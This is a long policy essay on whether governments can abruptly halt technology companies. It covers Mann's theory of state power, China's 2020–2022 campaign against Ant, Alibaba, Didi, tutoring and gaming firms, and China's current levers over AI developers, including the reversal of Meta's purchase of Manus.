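# Can governments abruptly restrain leading technology companies, and what would that mean for the AI race?

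## What it takes for a state to stop a leading technology company quickly

Governments regulate technology companies through taxes, licences, fines, lawsuits and technical standards, most of which take years to change what a company does. An abrupt constraint is a government act that stops or changes a company's main activity within days or weeks. China imposed several on its internet companies between 2020 and 2022, and in June 2026 a US government order took two models from the AI company Anthropic offline.

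Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A government might want to halt their work if it came to think the work too dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose this option, treats the option as existing only if governments that wanted to impose sufficient restrictions would still be able to. A government may have the legal right and the will to stop a company but still fail because it employs nobody who can tell whether the company has obeyed.

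### Two kinds of state power

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its legal right or political will to make them. The sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that state leaders can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. For example, a government might close a newspaper overnight without a hearing or a vote. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A state uses it when it deducts income tax from wages before workers receive them, which no state could do before about 1850.

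A state can have one of Mann's two kinds of power, despotic and infrastructural, without the other. He gives the example of a Red Queen who can order an execution on a whim, but whose subjects have much less to fear when they are out of her sight. State capacity corresponds closely to infrastructural power, which Mann thought industrial societies had developed to an extraordinary degree.

Mann used the two dimensions to define four types of state. Feudal states are low on both, while imperial states such as Rome had great despotic power but little control over daily life. Capitalist democracies come close to the type Mann called bureaucratic, "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards the authoritarian type, which is high on both, although Mann suspected that they traded some infrastructural power for despotic power. Neither mobilised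 its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

Mann wrote that a modern Western state can "enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its domains", but also judged democratic states to be strong against individuals and weaker groups and feeble against dominant ones, at least by historical standards. A frontier developer with rich investors and millions of customers looks more like a dominant group than an individual taxpayer.

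### The chain an order has to complete

For an abrupt constraint to work, a government has to notice the problem, decide to act, have legal authority, choose a target the order can reach, secure compliance, and then keep the measure in place despite court challenges, lobbying and its own second thoughts. Failure to meet any one of these six requirements can undo the rest.

Noticing danger is harder with AI than in most industries, because people outside the company cannot see what a new model can do. Some governments have begun to prepare. President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). China already has a general Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any emergency into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. A Chinese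 standards committee has adapted that scheme to AI, though much of the technical work remains, according to the paper. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) raises the possibility that governments may not worry enough to plan a halt until an emergency has already happened.

How long the decision takes depends heavily on who makes it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that Congress can take several years to act, but conceded that there are often good reasons to be slow because governments' powers are so grave. An executive branch can move much faster. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how authorities might interrupt AI systems, notes that the US government intervened in June 2026 only three days after the public release of the models involved.

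That episode also shows that an order can take effect while its legal basis remains unclear. According to Anthropic, the government cited national security authorities, but it did not publish the directive, and *The Law of Stop* found no stated legal basis for it. A company may well obey such an order on the first day and ask about its basis later, so weak legal authority is more likely to cause trouble when somebody sues than when the order is issued.

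A government's choice of target depends on geography and on what the company has already released. It can restrict any company, data centre, shipment of chips or particular model within its reach. Model weights, the numbers learned in training, are harder to control because anyone who holds them can run the model. If a developer has released an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, no order to that developer can undo the release. A government also has no direct authority over a developer abroad, so it has to act through what the developer imports, above all compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

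Infrastructural power matters most for compliance, because the company's own engineers have to carry out the order and officials have to be able to check that they did. Anyone with a browser can confirm that a chatbot is down, but an inspector needs access to the data centre, or at least trustworthy records from it, to confirm that a training run has paused.

The last step is to keep the measure in place after the first shock has passed, when companies go to court, investors complain, and ministers start to consider the economic costs. This pressure is serious because the sums are large. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

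Mann's distinction helps predict where different states will struggle. Despotic power helps a government decide, claim authority and hold its position, while infrastructural power helps it notice a problem, find a target it can reach and check compliance. A democracy would probably have more trouble making the decision and sticking to it. An authoritarian government should find both easier, but may learn of a problem late if subordinates and companies hide bad news.

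Long chains are also fragile because a government must succeed at every link. According to a summary on the website Contemporary Thinkers, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Implementation* (1973), a book on the troubles of a federal programme in Oakland, California, that every decision point requires someone's clearance. The probability of success therefore falls sharply as the clearances multiply, even under near-optimal conditions. If a government has an 80 per cent chance at each of the six links, its chance of completing all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent.

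This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the links are independent and that the government gets only one attempt at each. A determined leadership raises the odds at several links at once, and a government that fails can try again. With one retry at every link, the chance of success rises to 96 per cent per link and about 78 per cent for the whole chain. But each retry takes time, so retrying helps more with a reform that can run for several years than with an order that has to take effect this month.

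### What exactly a government would stop

Stopping a company means its main activity ceases, at least for a while. Slowing it means the activity continues at a lower pace. Redirecting it means the company keeps working at full speed on something else, for example because a regulator has closed one line of business or required it to move engineers and chips to safety research. Much of the current debate is about slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slower improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and expected progress to "still seem fast" under such a policy. The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation.

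Any of these measures can apply to development, which is research on a model and its training, or to deployment, which is letting people inside or outside the company use it. The June 2026 order concerned deployment, since it dealt with access to finished models. The training delay that Amodei disclosed in November slowed development, and the company itself announced it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

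*The Closing Window* considers a regime that would restrict development and leave most deployment alone. It would prohibit training above set compute thresholds and restrict research that might undermine the ban. People could go on running existing models, which the paper does not regard as catastrophically dangerous. If a developer did create a catastrophically dangerous model, the authorities would have to monitor its use as well. An order on deployment may be enough if a government is worried about how people are using the current model, but it has to restrict development if it is worried about what the next one could do.

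### The AI race

An AI race is competition in which companies or states speed up AI development, or cut safety measures, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, agreed that the companies are racing for market share and investors' money, but objected to letting the head of the leading company set the pace. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, whereas a government can slow every developer on its territory at once, which removes much of their reason to hurry. But a government that restrains its own companies may fear that a rival government will not do the same. This is presumably why more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, in an appeal described in *The Law of Stop*, asked for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.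 A government that cannot restrain its own companies could contribute little to such an arrangement.

### How fast is fast enough

Whether a delay of a month or a year matters depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. The best-known measure of that change comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. An agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which it succeeds on half the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, despite its name, the measure describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

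*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). Dividing a delay by 110 days gives the number of doublings it spans.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | about 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Five years | about 17 | roughly 100,000 times |

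Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for five years, so the last row is not a forecast. But it suggests that a five-year procedure, even if it succeeds, will end in a ruling on a technology very different from the one that prompted it. A reasonable convention is to call a constraint fast enough if it takes effect within one doubling, about 110 days after the problem appears. That period has to cover every step, including noticing the problem. A single METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, or about a tenth of a doubling. The convention is far too generous for an emergency such as an ongoing large cyberattack that uses an AI system, when a government has hours or days to act.

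METR's measure has two important limits. First, METR describes its tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which makes them "cleaner" than most paid work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about research work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, a leading developer, because Naam had little or no data from it. If the findings hold generally, a 90-day delay matters less than the table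 suggests, and governments have more time.

Statisticians have also questioned the measure itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This irregularity lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, so it affects comparisons with older models more than comparisons among recent ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. This is fairly reassuring because the yardstick depends only on the doubling time. METR may also have hired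 stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

The second limit is that a suspension sets a company back by its full length only if development itself stops. When a government suspends public access to a model, the company's researchers can normally go on using it, and AI now contributes a good deal to AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised a METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A developer that cannot serve customers may even have spare chips for training. After ninety days without public access, it would have lost ninety days of sales but might still finish its next model on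 schedule.

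## How China restrained its internet companies between 2020 and 2022

Between November 2020 and the middle of 2022, the Chinese government halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined China's biggest online retailer and removed the country's leading ride-hailing app from app stores. It also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited how long children could play online games. Few governments have restrained so many leading technology companies in so short a time. The campaign is probably the best available evidence of how fast a powerful state can act against large technology companies and how long it keeps up the pressure, although these companies mostly served consumers and the main measures did not concern frontier AI.

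### Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group runs the payment app Alipay and had built a large business in small online loans. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. China Daily reported that it planned to raise $34.4 billion, which would have exceeded the record $29.4 billion raised by the oil company Saudi Aramco a year earlier. At a financial conference in Shanghai on 24 October, Jack Ma, the founder of both Ant and the online retailer Alibaba, accused China's state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality. He also called the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank regulation, a "club for the elderly".

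Angela Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) traces the official reaction. On 31 October a financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat similar financial activities alike, whatever kind of company ran them. On 2 November four regulators, including the central bank, summoned Ma and Ant's top executives. The same day, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Banks had been funding almost 98 per cent of Ant's lending, so Ant would have needed roughly fifteen times as much of its own money to lend the same amount.

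The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing on the evening of 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites Article 26 of the registration rules for its technology board. It says Ant might no longer qualify because of the summons, which Ant had received only the day before, and a change in the regulatory environment. Regulators were responsible for both. Less than an hour after the exchange's notice, Ant announced that it was suspending the Hong Kong listing too (Yang, 2020, *Ant Group's IPO in Shanghai and Hong Kong halted*).

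China's securities regulator defended the suspension of Ant Group's IPO as a legal decision by the Shanghai exchange, according to *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* (Shi, 2020). But the decision probably came from much higher up. *Tech-tonic Shifts* (Collier) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that President Xi Jinping had personally approved the suspension.

Regulators suspended Ant's share sale ten days after Ma's speech, but Ant's business kept running. Changing that business took far longer. Regulators summoned Ant again in December 2020 and, because it seemed slow to comply, once more in April 2021, along with twelve other financial technology companies. By early 2023, when DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists to assess the results, Ant had sold half of its lending business to state companies, Ma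 had lost control of Ant, and regulators were placing the whole group under the rules for financial holding companies.

### Alibaba's antitrust fine

On 24 December 2020 China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), raided Alibaba, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. SAMR was investigating "choose one from two", Alibaba's practice of pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. On 10 April 2021 SAMR ruled that Alibaba had abused a dominant market position and fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion).

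SAMR fined Alibaba 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. The law firm CMS gives the legal basis as Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law. The previous record antitrust fine in China, which the law firm Han Kun puts at 6.088 billion yuan, was a third as large.

The case took 107 days from raid to fine, whereas large cases of this kind can take years. It moved quickly partly because Alibaba didn't contest it. SAMR presented its formal objections on 6 April, and Alibaba waived its rights to comment, mount a defence and have a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. SAMR published its decision on 10 April. Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty the same day and promised full compliance, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2021).

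Alibaba could afford the fine, which TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, put at about a week and a half of the company's revenue. The order to end exclusive dealing and the accompanying guidance document, which contained sixteen requests, mattered more. The guidance went well beyond antitrust, into data protection and the treatment of merchants. It was not legally binding, but Alibaba had to report on its compliance for three years. Alibaba also promised to spend billions of dollars on lower fees and better services for merchants, which no law required. SAMR and other agencies then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar practices.

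The Alibaba case falls just within the 110-day convention for a fast constraint, but only if the count starts at the raid. The problem was years older, since JD.com, a rival retailer, had complained to regulators about the practice in 2015.

### The data-security review of Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, had urged Didi to examine its data security before listing. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days later it had Didi's app removed from app stores. According to Collier, Didi eventually had to take down more than 25 apps.

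The CAC's rules for such reviews dated from April 2020, but it had never used them in a major case against a technology company. After a year-long review, the CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022 under three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The personal information law had taken effect only in November 2021, and critics objected that the CAC was applying it to earlier conduct. The CAC withheld a full explanation, citing national security. Didi had left the New York exchange a month before the fine, and it could not register new users again until January 2023.

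Of the three cases, Didi's comes closest to an abrupt constraint on a company's main activity. The order immediately cut off growth in a business that depends on recruiting passengers and drivers, though people who already had the app could keep using it.

### Tutoring and games

The ban on for-profit tutoring went further than any of these measures. Regulators were still treating tutoring companies mildly in the first half of 2021, when two of the best known, Zuoyebang and Yuanfudao, paid fines of 2.5 million yuan (about $389,000) for unfair competition. In July, the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued a directive against for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which forced companies to abandon their core business or re-register as non-profits. Although the directive was a policy document, not a statute, it eliminated most of the industry within months. One specialist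 DigiChina consulted described the sector as "obliterated".

The government restrained games companies through its control over licences. A company needs official approval to publish a new game in China, and regulators stopped granting approvals from the summer of 2021 until April 2022. Games already on the market stayed on sale. In August 2021 the press and publication regulator also limited minors to one hour of online play a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Officials then called in the leading companies to make sure they enforced the limit.

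### Why officials could move so quickly

The table shows how much the speed varied with the measure.

| Case | Lead authority | First formal step | First effect | Easing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Financial regulators and the Shanghai exchange | Summons, 2 November 2020 | Listing suspended after one day | Restructuring "basically complete" in January 2023 |
| Alibaba | SAMR | Raid, 24 December 2020 | Fine and order after 107 days | Compliance reports for three years |
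| Didi | CAC | Review, 2 July 2021 | No new users from the same day | Apps restored in January 2023 |
| Tutoring | Central Party and government offices | Directive, July 2021 | Conversion to non-profits within months | None by early 2023 |
| Games | Press and publication regulator | Approvals stop, summer 2021 | No new titles from that point | Approvals resume, April 2022 |

The fastest measures worked through a third party or a permit. Officials needed a decision from one stock exchange to stop Ant's listing, and they stopped Didi's growth by having a few app stores remove its app. Neither measure required Ant's or Didi's engineers to change anything, and anybody could check the result. The Alibaba order took longer because SAMR had to gather evidence and prove an abuse, and only Alibaba could change how it treated its merchants.

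Chinese regulators also rely heavily on informal tools. They can summon executives for an "administrative interview" without first proving that anyone has broken the law, and companies usually do what they ask in order to stay in business. Companies can challenge the government in court, but Zhang finds that few do. Sometimes companies make changes before regulators ask. TechNode reported that JD.com's financial arm and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, were preparing changes like Ant's, although no proceeding against either had been made public.

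Finally, on 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the excessive expansion of capital. SAMR raided Alibaba within two weeks. In Mann's terms, much of this speed came from despotic power, but the control over exchanges, app stores and licences was infrastructural power, and many democracies have some version of that control.

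### The 2018 reorganisation

Restructuring the government also helped. Before 2018, several agencies with overlapping powers regulated each part of the internet economy. They competed for attractive cases, passed difficult ones to each other, and left gaps that companies could exploit. In March 2018 the Party leadership reorganised more than eighty central bodies and concentrated control over finance, competition and data in fewer agencies, though it did not create a single internet regulator.

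Authority became concentrated to different degrees in finance, competition policy and data security, as measured by how many agencies could block a decision, how independently the lead agency could decide, and how closely the Party and the state agency were integrated. Finance changed least. The government merged the banking and insurance regulators and gave the central bank the job of drafting major rules for both industries, but three agencies could still obstruct each other. In competition policy, SAMR became the only antitrust enforcer, taking over from three agencies, one of which had only about a dozen people working on antitrust. The bureau in charge still answered to a larger ministry. Authority became most concentrated in data security, where the CAC answered directly to a Party commission that Xi chaired and no other agency could veto its decisions.

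These differences may explain why the three main cases took such different courses. In finance, the securities regulator wanted a successful listing and approved Ant's application in about two months, while the central bank worried about Ant's lending and was drafting stricter rules. Nobody settled the disagreement until the last moment, so the suspension of the listing looked sudden. SAMR had one team and a settled procedure, and it produced a long, reasoned decision against Alibaba. The CAC needed nobody's agreement and had little duty to explain itself, so its action against Didi was quick and opaque.

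The account is plausible but hard to test with three cases. Action was abrupt in both the least and the most concentrated fields, so concentration alone does not predict speed. Differences between the tasks may explain as much, since suspending a listing is easier than proving an abuse of market power. The reorganisation also cannot explain the timing, because SAMR had its new powers from 2018 but opened no formal antitrust case against Alibaba until December 2020.

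Better evidence comes from the regulation of working conditions for couriers and drivers, which several agencies still shared after the reorganisation. The leadership called for better protection, but little meaningful enforcement followed. This suggests that concentrated authority was necessary for fast action, or at least very useful, but that agencies still waited for a political signal before they used it.

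### Zhang's account: long neglect, then excess

Zhang is more interested in why the signal came so late and why the response was so strong. In her model, China's top leaders have enormous power but little specialised knowledge, so they depend on regulators to tell them about problems. Regulators depend on the leaders for their careers, so they have good reason to keep quiet about an industry's faults while the leaders are promoting it.

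The Chinese government promoted internet companies for years. In 2015 it launched an "Internet Plus" programme to spread digital technology through the economy, and its annual work reports from 2018 to 2020 all promised tolerant and cautious regulation. The companies encouraged this approach by hiring former officials, paying for academic research and conferences, and selling early stakes to investors with political connections. Lawmakers spent five years on an e-commerce law and, after heavy lobbying, removed or weakened many of the stricter duties in the early drafts. Censorship also let problems grow, because angry customers and workers had few ways to reach the leadership until a problem became a public crisis.

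Once the leaders do take notice, the same hierarchy pushes agencies to act, because every agency wants to show loyalty and a campaign is a chance to gain staff, money and powers. SAMR's antitrust bureau, for example, rose in rank in November 2021 and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. Because courts rarely restrain the agencies, Zhang expects them to go too far.

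Peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched savers with borrowers, had already gone through this cycle. The industry grew with almost no supervision until one large site, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud that had taken almost 50 billion yuan from more than 900,000 people. Protests broke out in 34 cities. By the end of 2020 regulators had closed nearly the whole industry.

Zhang's model explains the five-year wait after JD.com's complaint much better than the reorganisation does. It fits less well where there was no sudden crisis. Children's gaming had long worried officials, and Alibaba's exclusive contracts were already known in 2020. In those cases, the leaders' priorities seem to have changed more than what they knew. The model allows for this, since it also describes leaders who shift between growth, stability and nationalism as circumstances change, but that flexibility makes it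 harder to prove wrong.

The two accounts are compatible, since the reorganisation gave agencies the means to act and the leadership's change of mind gave them a reason. Together they suggest that China was slow at the first two links in the chain, noticing a problem and deciding to act, and very fast at the next three. In an emergency, the time spent noticing and deciding counts too, so a government that takes five years to react to a complaint and then acts within days is not fast.

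### Did Jack Ma's speech cause the campaign?

In the popular version of events, Ma insulted the regulators and Xi took revenge on him and then on the whole industry. The timing partly supports this. The government was still promising tolerant regulation in May 2020, and the exchange would almost certainly have let Ant list on 5 November if nothing had intervened. TechNode judged in June 2021 that Ma's two companies had suffered by far the biggest consequences.

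But regulators had been preparing new rules for years. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told DigiChina that anyone who claimed not to have seen the campaign coming "wasn't looking". The central bank was drafting stricter requirements for financial technology companies in 2018 and published draft rules for financial holding companies in September 2020, after Ant had applied to list. SAMR had been studying competition among internet companies since 2019. It released draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms about two and a half weeks after the speech, too soon for most agencies to have written them from scratch. Work on the data security and personal information laws also began in 2018.

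The story also doesn't explain why these companies were targeted. Ma had no stake in Tencent or the tutoring industry that would explain the action against them, and Didi angered the CAC by its own conduct. The tutoring ban also had a separate origin. Hofman (2021), in *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector*, points out that the Five-Year Plan published that spring had already listed after-school tutoring and the platform economy among the sectors for tighter control.

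Zhang reads the speech as Ma's last attempt to head off rules he could see coming. If so, the speech and the tightening each helped cause the other. Officials also reportedly disliked Ant's ownership structure because an investigation had found that politically connected investors stood to profit from the listing.

Ma's speech probably determined when the campaign began and how harshly regulators treated Ant, but the campaign would likely have come anyway, perhaps more slowly. The regulators could respond to Ma within ten days because they had spent at least two years on the rules. A government that began drafting rules only after an emergency had started would find it much harder to act as quickly.

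### The easing from 2022 to 2023

The pressure eased gradually. Regulators resumed game approvals in April 2022, and in May Liu He publicly supported the healthy development of internet platforms. Regulators closed Didi's case with a fine in July. At their annual economic conference in December, China's leaders promised to support platform companies in creating jobs and competing abroad. In January 2023, the banking regulator Guo Shuqing said the correction of financial businesses at 14 large platforms was "basically complete", and Didi returned to the app stores.

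The government eased its restrictions when the economy was weak after three years of strict Covid controls, investors had lost more than $1 trillion in the value of Chinese technology shares, and US export controls had made the government more dependent on its own companies for innovation. No court had forced it to retreat. In Didi's case, the easing came partly because officials had finished their work, but the government's promises of support came when growth was poor, which suggests that economic harm was also a large part of the reason. The leadership also showed signs of doubting its approach. In January 2023 the national legislature invited an address from a professor who argued that heavy regulation was holding back the digital economy.

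Much of the new regulation survived, including the data laws, and so did the larger antitrust bureau and Ant's new structure. Guo had spoken only about finance, and he promised "normalized supervision", meaning routine oversight in place of sudden campaigns. State bodies were also acquiring "golden shares", small stakes that can carry a board seat or a say over content.

Measures that withheld something profitable from a company, such as new users or new games, lasted roughly nine to eighteen months. Changes to laws, ownership and institutions lasted longer and were easier to maintain. Tutoring was an exception, perhaps because the government had ended the business altogether and few companies were soon left to lobby for its return. If a government with so few domestic checks found it hard to keep up such pressure for two years, a government that answers to voters and courts should expect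 to find a halt harder to sustain.

### What Beijing achieved and what it did not

The companies complied quickly. By December 2021 the head of the antitrust authority was claiming early success against "choose one from two". Ant accepted bank-like regulation, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put off a share sale after officials warned it about data security. Companies with large amounts of user data now needed a security review before listing abroad.

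It is harder to show that the campaign redirected the companies' investment. Beijing wanted them to invest more in "hard technology", such as semiconductors, new materials and aerospace, and less in new ways to sell groceries. In response, Alibaba pledged $1 billion to support developers and start-ups, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, raised $10 billion to develop delivery vehicles and robots. But some of the spending that observers credit to the campaign began earlier. Alibaba announced its $28 billion investment in cloud computing in April 2020, six months before Ma's speech, and had unveiled its first AI chip in 2019.

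Results were even harder to obtain, since a government cannot order a company to invent a product. Collier concluded that the push for hard technology had so far failed to improve industries that need decades to grow. Hofman warned that the policy could undermine its own goal, because China's three biggest spenders on research and development, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, were all private companies.

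The campaign also did less to reduce the power of the largest companies than its severity suggested. SAMR examined many past takeovers that companies had failed to report, but the law limited each fine to 500,000 yuan, and SAMR did not undo the deals. In July 2021, it blocked a merger between two video-game streaming sites, Huya and Douyu, but Tencent already controlled one and shared control of the other. That month it also approved Tencent's purchase of China's second-largest search engine without conditions. Lobbying continued throughout the campaign, and the final antitrust guidelines of February 2021 dropped several draft provisions that would have made cases against platforms easier to prove.

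Alibaba and Tencent also kept most of the data that gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. The central bank had pressed them for years to share it, but privacy law required users' consent, which the companies had cited as a reason to refuse. So Beijing was more successful at making companies stop specific practices or accept specific structures than at changing how the market worked.

### Which companies were hit and which were spared

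The campaign targeted companies that dealt with the public: online lenders, retailers, ride-hailing and food-delivery services, tutoring companies, and social media and game publishers. It affected almost no makers of robots, semiconductors, business software or biotechnology, which is why Creemers objects to the phrase "tech crackdown" and prefers the government's word, "rectification". He adds that, except in tutoring, Beijing never wanted to get rid of the companies it targeted, and that it repeatedly stressed their importance to China's development in policy documents.

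Officials had several reasons to act against consumer platforms. The platforms' loans could threaten the banks, their contracts imposed harsh terms on merchants and drivers, and their records could expose sensitive information, such as the movements of senior officials in Didi's location data. Action against the companies was also popular, because many of their users and workers were unhappy with them. Collier argues that the Party saw the companies' wealth and influence as a possible second centre of power.

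The internet companies were also easier to give up. Jude Blanchette, an American analyst whom Hofman quotes, said Xi did not care whether meals arrived 14 per cent faster, and would gladly see capital move to fields he thought mattered more to China's future. Slowing a delivery app did not weaken China against the United States in the way that slowing its chip industry would have. The campaign therefore shows what Beijing could do to companies whose growth it was willing to sacrifice, but it is much weaker evidence about companies on which its technological ambitions depend.

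## Whether China could do the same to its AI developers

The Chinese government now has more formal control over AI companies than it had over internet companies in 2020. Ant and Didi grew for years before regulators settled on rules for them, whereas the first binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. But most of these rules cover what companies offer to the Chinese public or send abroad, and few affect training.

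### Registering and removing AI services

Under Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a company must register its model with the CAC, the regulator that acted against Didi, and pass a security assessment before it can offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that might shape opinion or mobilise people. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a national standard of April 2025 requires the company to keep documents showing that its training data complies with the rules and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

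The CAC can withhold registration, and withholding permits was one of the fastest measures of 2020–2022. If the CAC stopped registering new models, as the press regulator stopped approving new games in 2021, companies could not legally launch those models in China. Models already on the register would stay online.

Article 21 of the same measures lets regulators order the suspension of an existing service when a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. The CAC can also tell app stores to remove an app, as it did with Didi's. Companies sometimes withdraw a product on their own. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some major platforms suspended chatbots that play human-like characters after new rules came out in 2026.

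A company that keeps a model for its own researchers does not have to register it, so neither power would stop a training run.

### Control over chips

Beijing can influence training more directly through compute. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Such guidance slows companies only gradually, because they keep the chips they already have.

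The state is also becoming a supplier of compute. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies is pushing them to invest more in compute, and the current Five-Year Plan mentions compute leasing and national monitoring and dispatch. A developer that rents its chips from a state-owned data centre could lose them within hours. Alibaba, by contrast, runs its own cloud business, so officials would have to order it to switch off its own machines. If more of China's training moves into state-owned data centres, a halt will become easier to enforce.

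### The review of Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing's most forceful known intervention in an AI company concerned who owned it. The company, Butterfly Effect, was a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, and in late December Meta bought it for about $2 billion.

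China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). China blocked it under foreign investment rules that took effect in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that foreign investors must file for review before they take control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, and that "control" includes material influence over its staff or technology. The review can have three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last. They can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can make the parties undo a prohibited deal that has already been completed.

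On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). The decision came 109 days after the commerce ministry's announcement, almost exactly as long as SAMR took to fine Alibaba. Zhou thinks it is probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under these rules. Moving to Singapore did not protect Manus because, in Zhou's reading, regulators cared about where its technology, engineers and data had come from, not where it had registered its parent company.

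Undoing the purchase took longer than prohibiting it. Manus employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and the investors who sold their shares had been paid, according to Capital Brief. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). Early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta took over on 29 December, in a notice quoted in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By early September, about eight months after the sale, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's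 *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

Beijing reversed a completed deal between an American buyer and Manus, a company based in Singapore. It had unusual leverage, since the two founders had come to Beijing for meetings in March and, as Quartz (2026) noted, could not leave afterwards. But its aim was to keep Chinese AI from coming under American ownership. Manus went on running its service throughout, and Beijing did not ask it to make its agent less capable. The case is strong evidence that Beijing can force an AI company to comply, but little evidence of whether it would ever want to slow one down.

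### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export or may not export at all. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs.

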